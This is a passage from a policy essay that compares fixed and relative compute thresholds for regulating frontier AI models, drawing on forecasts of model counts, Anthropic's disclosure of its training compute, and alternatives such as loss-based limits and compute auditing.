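A relative threshold would give a regulator a steady number of new models each year, but that only helps if those are the models that pose the risk. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends partly on where the risk comes from. A fixed threshold fits better if a model is dangerous because of the absolute amount of compute that went into it, while a relative threshold fits better if it is dangerous because it is close to the largest models of its time.

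### Earlier proposals and the paper's reception

The idea predates the forecast by Kumar and Manning, who refer readers to an appendix of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. That paper defines frontier models as highly capable models that might pose severe risks to public safety. By this definition, a model doesn't stop being a frontier model because someone trains a larger one.

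Heim and Koessler assumed that regulators would update the threshold, and the study Heim later co-wrote for the European Commission listed a relative threshold as one option. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, was more critical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that fixed thresholds are a poor safeguard because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She preferred thresholds that adjust as models change, used together with other measures of risk.

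The Institute for Law & AI published *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which first appeared in a law journal. The paper recommends a threshold that triggers further scrutiny, along with a way to update that threshold. Much like Kumar and Manning, it makes the choice of threshold depend on the risk that a law targets.

Kumar and Manning released their paper in April 2025 and presented it as a poster at ICML's Workshop on Technical AI Governance. They thank Anderljung and Heim for feedback. The Center for Data Innovation has since approached the same question differently. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), it complains that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover a couple of hundred, using numbers from Epoch AI.

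### The case for a relative threshold

A regulator could choose how many models a relative threshold covers by adjusting how far below the largest run it sits. Kumar and Manning also forecast medians of 6 to 8 new models a year within 0.5 OOM of the largest run (at least about a third of its compute) and 20 to 24 within 1.5 OOM (at least about a thirtieth). Neither count shows much of a trend up to 2028.

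The yearly counts vary more than those medians suggest. From 2020 to 2023, the number of models within 1 OOM of each year's largest was 7, 19, 16 and 11. A regulator with just enough staff for 2020 would have had far too few in 2021. Still, the number fell after 2021, while fixed thresholds captured more models every year. For example, the total above 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 at the end of 2020 to 54 at the end of 2023. The narrowest band was the steadiest, with 3, 4, 5 and 5 models.

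A relative threshold also updates automatically. Lawmakers would have to agree on the rule once, and afterwards the regulator would only have to determine the size of the largest training run. Changing the fixed figures in the EU and California requires a new legal act each time.

The growing reach of fixed thresholds has become a political issue in the United States. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The bill would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St., in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The forecast gives more support to the claim that the bill's reach would grow than to the claim that it would cover most of Silicon Valley. Its median is 165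 such models worldwide by the end of 2028, and many companies would have several of them. The true total could be much higher, since the dataset misses smaller models, but it would have to be many times higher to include most start-ups.

Sacks also argued that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A relative threshold would address that complaint better than a fixed one. A company that trains a model within 1 OOM of the largest uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model required, so it can probably afford to comply.

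The safety argument for a relative threshold is that people understand the largest models least. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP. If dangerous abilities also arrive suddenly, a regulator would want to examine each new largest model closely, and would learn less from another model of a familiar size.

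Some researchers think these jumps come from how people score the tests. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer will show a sudden jump even if the model improves smoothly. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter. For example, people care how often a self-driving car crashes, and near misses don't count as crashes. On either view, the largest models are the most likely to do something for the first time.

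### Dangers that stay the same

The case for a relative threshold is weaker when regulators already know about the danger. If a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, it can still do so after someone trains a model a hundred times larger. But a relative threshold would then no longer cover new models the size of the first.

Better algorithms make this worse, because later developers can reach the same ability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that improvements in language model algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. The table applies that rate to an ability that takes slightly more than 10^26 FLOP in January 2026. The largest training run in the table starts at 5×10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and grows 4.1-fold a year, as in Kumar and Manning's forecast.

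| January | Compute needed for the ability (FLOP) | Relative threshold (FLOP) | Which thresholds cover a new model with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 5×10^25 | 10^25, 10^26 and relative |
| 2027 | 4×10^25 | 2×10^26 | 10^25 only |
| 2028 | 1.6×10^25 | 8×10^26 | 10^25 only |
| 2029 | 6×10^24 | 3×10^27 | None |

The gap between the relative threshold and the compute needed for the ability widens by a factor of ten every year. A fixed threshold also fails, but more slowly, because only the compute needed for the ability changes. To keep covering this danger, a regulator would have to lower the fixed threshold by more than half each year, and the number of covered models would then grow even faster than in the forecast.

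If the largest known training run does not grow, the relative threshold stays at 5×10^25, but new models with the ability would still fall below it after nine months.

The best reply is that defences improve. Some harms depend on the gap between attacker and defender. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous when nobody else has found them. Once stronger models have helped defenders fix those flaws, the older model can do much less damage, and its distance from the frontier becomes a reasonable guide to its risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that careful work at the frontier could give people time to prepare defences before an ability spreads.

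That works less well for biological weapons. Software companies can send out a fix in days, while a new vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and give to people. So the answer to Kumar and Manning's question seems to vary by harm, and whichever threshold a law uses will be wrong for some harms if the law targets several.

Neither fixed nor relative thresholds help much with some dangerous models. Researchers built MegaSyn to design drug molecules, then reversed its goal as an experiment. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. Specialised scientific models can take far less compute than the largest language models, so they would fall far below any threshold for general-purpose models.

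### Practical problems

A developer can't know where a relative threshold will be when a model is finished. Kumar and Manning's example fixes the reference point for three months, and training and testing may well take longer. But the record for the largest run can only rise, so a model below the threshold when training starts will still be below it on release, and its developer won't face duties it hadn't expected. A developer whose model starts above the threshold might waste money preparing for duties that no longer apply by release.

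The exception is when the regulator corrects an overestimate of the largest training run. The threshold then falls, and models that developers thought were exempt come into scope. The law could handle this by applying each correction only to training runs that start after it.

Estimates of the largest run could easily be wrong. Sacks puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, twice Epoch AI's figure for the largest known run, and using Sacks's figure instead would double the threshold. Estimates for a single model can be further off. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3×10^26 FLOP, but after the company's December statement thinks several took less than 10^26.

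Underestimating the compute used in the largest run does less harm than overestimating it. If a company keeps the largest run secret, the threshold is too low and the regulator covers more models than it meant to, whereas an overestimate leaves out models that should be covered. A regulator could therefore count only runs whose compute it has verified, and accept some extra work. Verification may be feasible. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that strong auditing could keep errors in companies' compute disclosures to about 6%, even if the companies try to cheat.

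A harder problem is that one very large run could exempt many other models from regulatory duties. Nesov guesses that a large Anthropic model planned for 2027 might take 1.5×10^27 FLOP to train. If so, it would triple the relative threshold to 1.5×10^26 FLOP, and new models between the old and new thresholds would be exempt although nothing about them had changed.

The company with the largest run would benefit too, because many of its smaller models would fall below the threshold. It could also use the large model to make small ones that are nearly as capable. The Center for Data Innovation points to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, as a way to do this at a fraction of the cost. Fixed thresholds have the same weakness, but with a relative threshold, the large run also raises the amount of compute at which the small model would be regulated.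 The EU's way of counting compute helps somewhat, since it includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data for training.

The law could limit how fast the threshold rises, but this would bring back some of the growth in the number of covered models that a relative threshold is meant to prevent. If the threshold could at most double each year while the largest run grew 4.1-fold, the gap would widen by 0.3 OOM a year. At about 15 models per OOM, the rule would cover roughly five more new models each year than the year before. A better option might be to base the threshold on the average of the largest runs at several leading companies, calculated on a logarithmic scale. One company's jump would then move the threshold less, and the threshold would still keep up with the industry.

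Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens to a model once the threshold rises above its compute. Kumar and Manning's example covers models from a given three-month period but doesn't specify how long the rules apply to them. If the rules stop applying when the threshold passes a model, the regulator's workload stays level, but it no longer oversees models that millions of people may still be using. At the forecast's growth rate, a model with twice the threshold's compute would fall below the threshold after six months.

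If the duties last as long as a model is in use, the number of models subject to them keeps growing even under a relative threshold. The yearly medians add up to about 60 models from 2025 to 2028, compared with 81 above the higher fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the relative threshold reduces the number of regulated models by less than its flat yearly count suggests.

A law could also use both kinds of threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals with several tiers, in which developers of smaller models have lighter duties. A fixed lower tier could require light duties such as registration and incident reports, and a relative upper tier could require intensive testing. The number of models in the lower tier would keep growing, but each would take little of the regulator's time. This would fit Kumar and Manning's suggestion of lighter duties for less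 risky models. By 2029, such a law would still miss the biological weapon model in the table unless the regulator lowered the fixed threshold.

### Anthropic's disclosure

All of these proposals assume that training compute is a fair guide to which models are the most advanced. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP is a reason to doubt this, since some of those models had advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also made the statement. The figure includes post-training, so a stricter count wouldn't bring these models above 10^26 FLOP.

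A fixed threshold of 10^26 therefore misses some of the year's most capable models. In California, Anthropic would not have to produce a model report for them, though it would still have company-wide duties if any of its models exceeded the threshold. The word "most" in the statement allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26.

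A relative threshold would do only slightly better. Anthropic says that many of its models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If the largest run used 5×10^26 FLOP, a relative threshold would cover a Claude model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP but not one trained with 4×10^25. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, Sacks's figure, it would cover neither. The EU's threshold, which critics call outdated, would cover both. It is the most likely of the three to include these models because it is low enough to cover many others that nobody considers advanced.

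The disclosure also worries people who want international agreements to slow AI development. backslashN argues that such agreements depend on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, which gets harder as the necessary compute falls. Nesov replies that the difficulty depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, which may still be above 10^26 FLOP.

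*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the main training run. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

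A threshold set at a particular loss would account for more efficient training methods, because they let a model reach a lower loss with the same compute. It would stay at roughly the same level of ability as algorithms improved, which neither a fixed nor a relative compute threshold would do.

But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to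 find better training methods.

The Center for Data Innovation would rather define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities, with a federal body updating the definition. That avoids using a stand-in for those capabilities, but a regulator can only test models that already exist and would still need a first filter, such as compute, to decide which ones to test.

Dean and Larsen propose that each company log its workloads and disclose what share of its compute goes to research on new capabilities. In their example, that share is 66% at a company under no limit and 20% at one that has agreed to slow down. A limit on compute for this research would cover the experiments used to develop better algorithms, which a threshold on training runs doesn't count.
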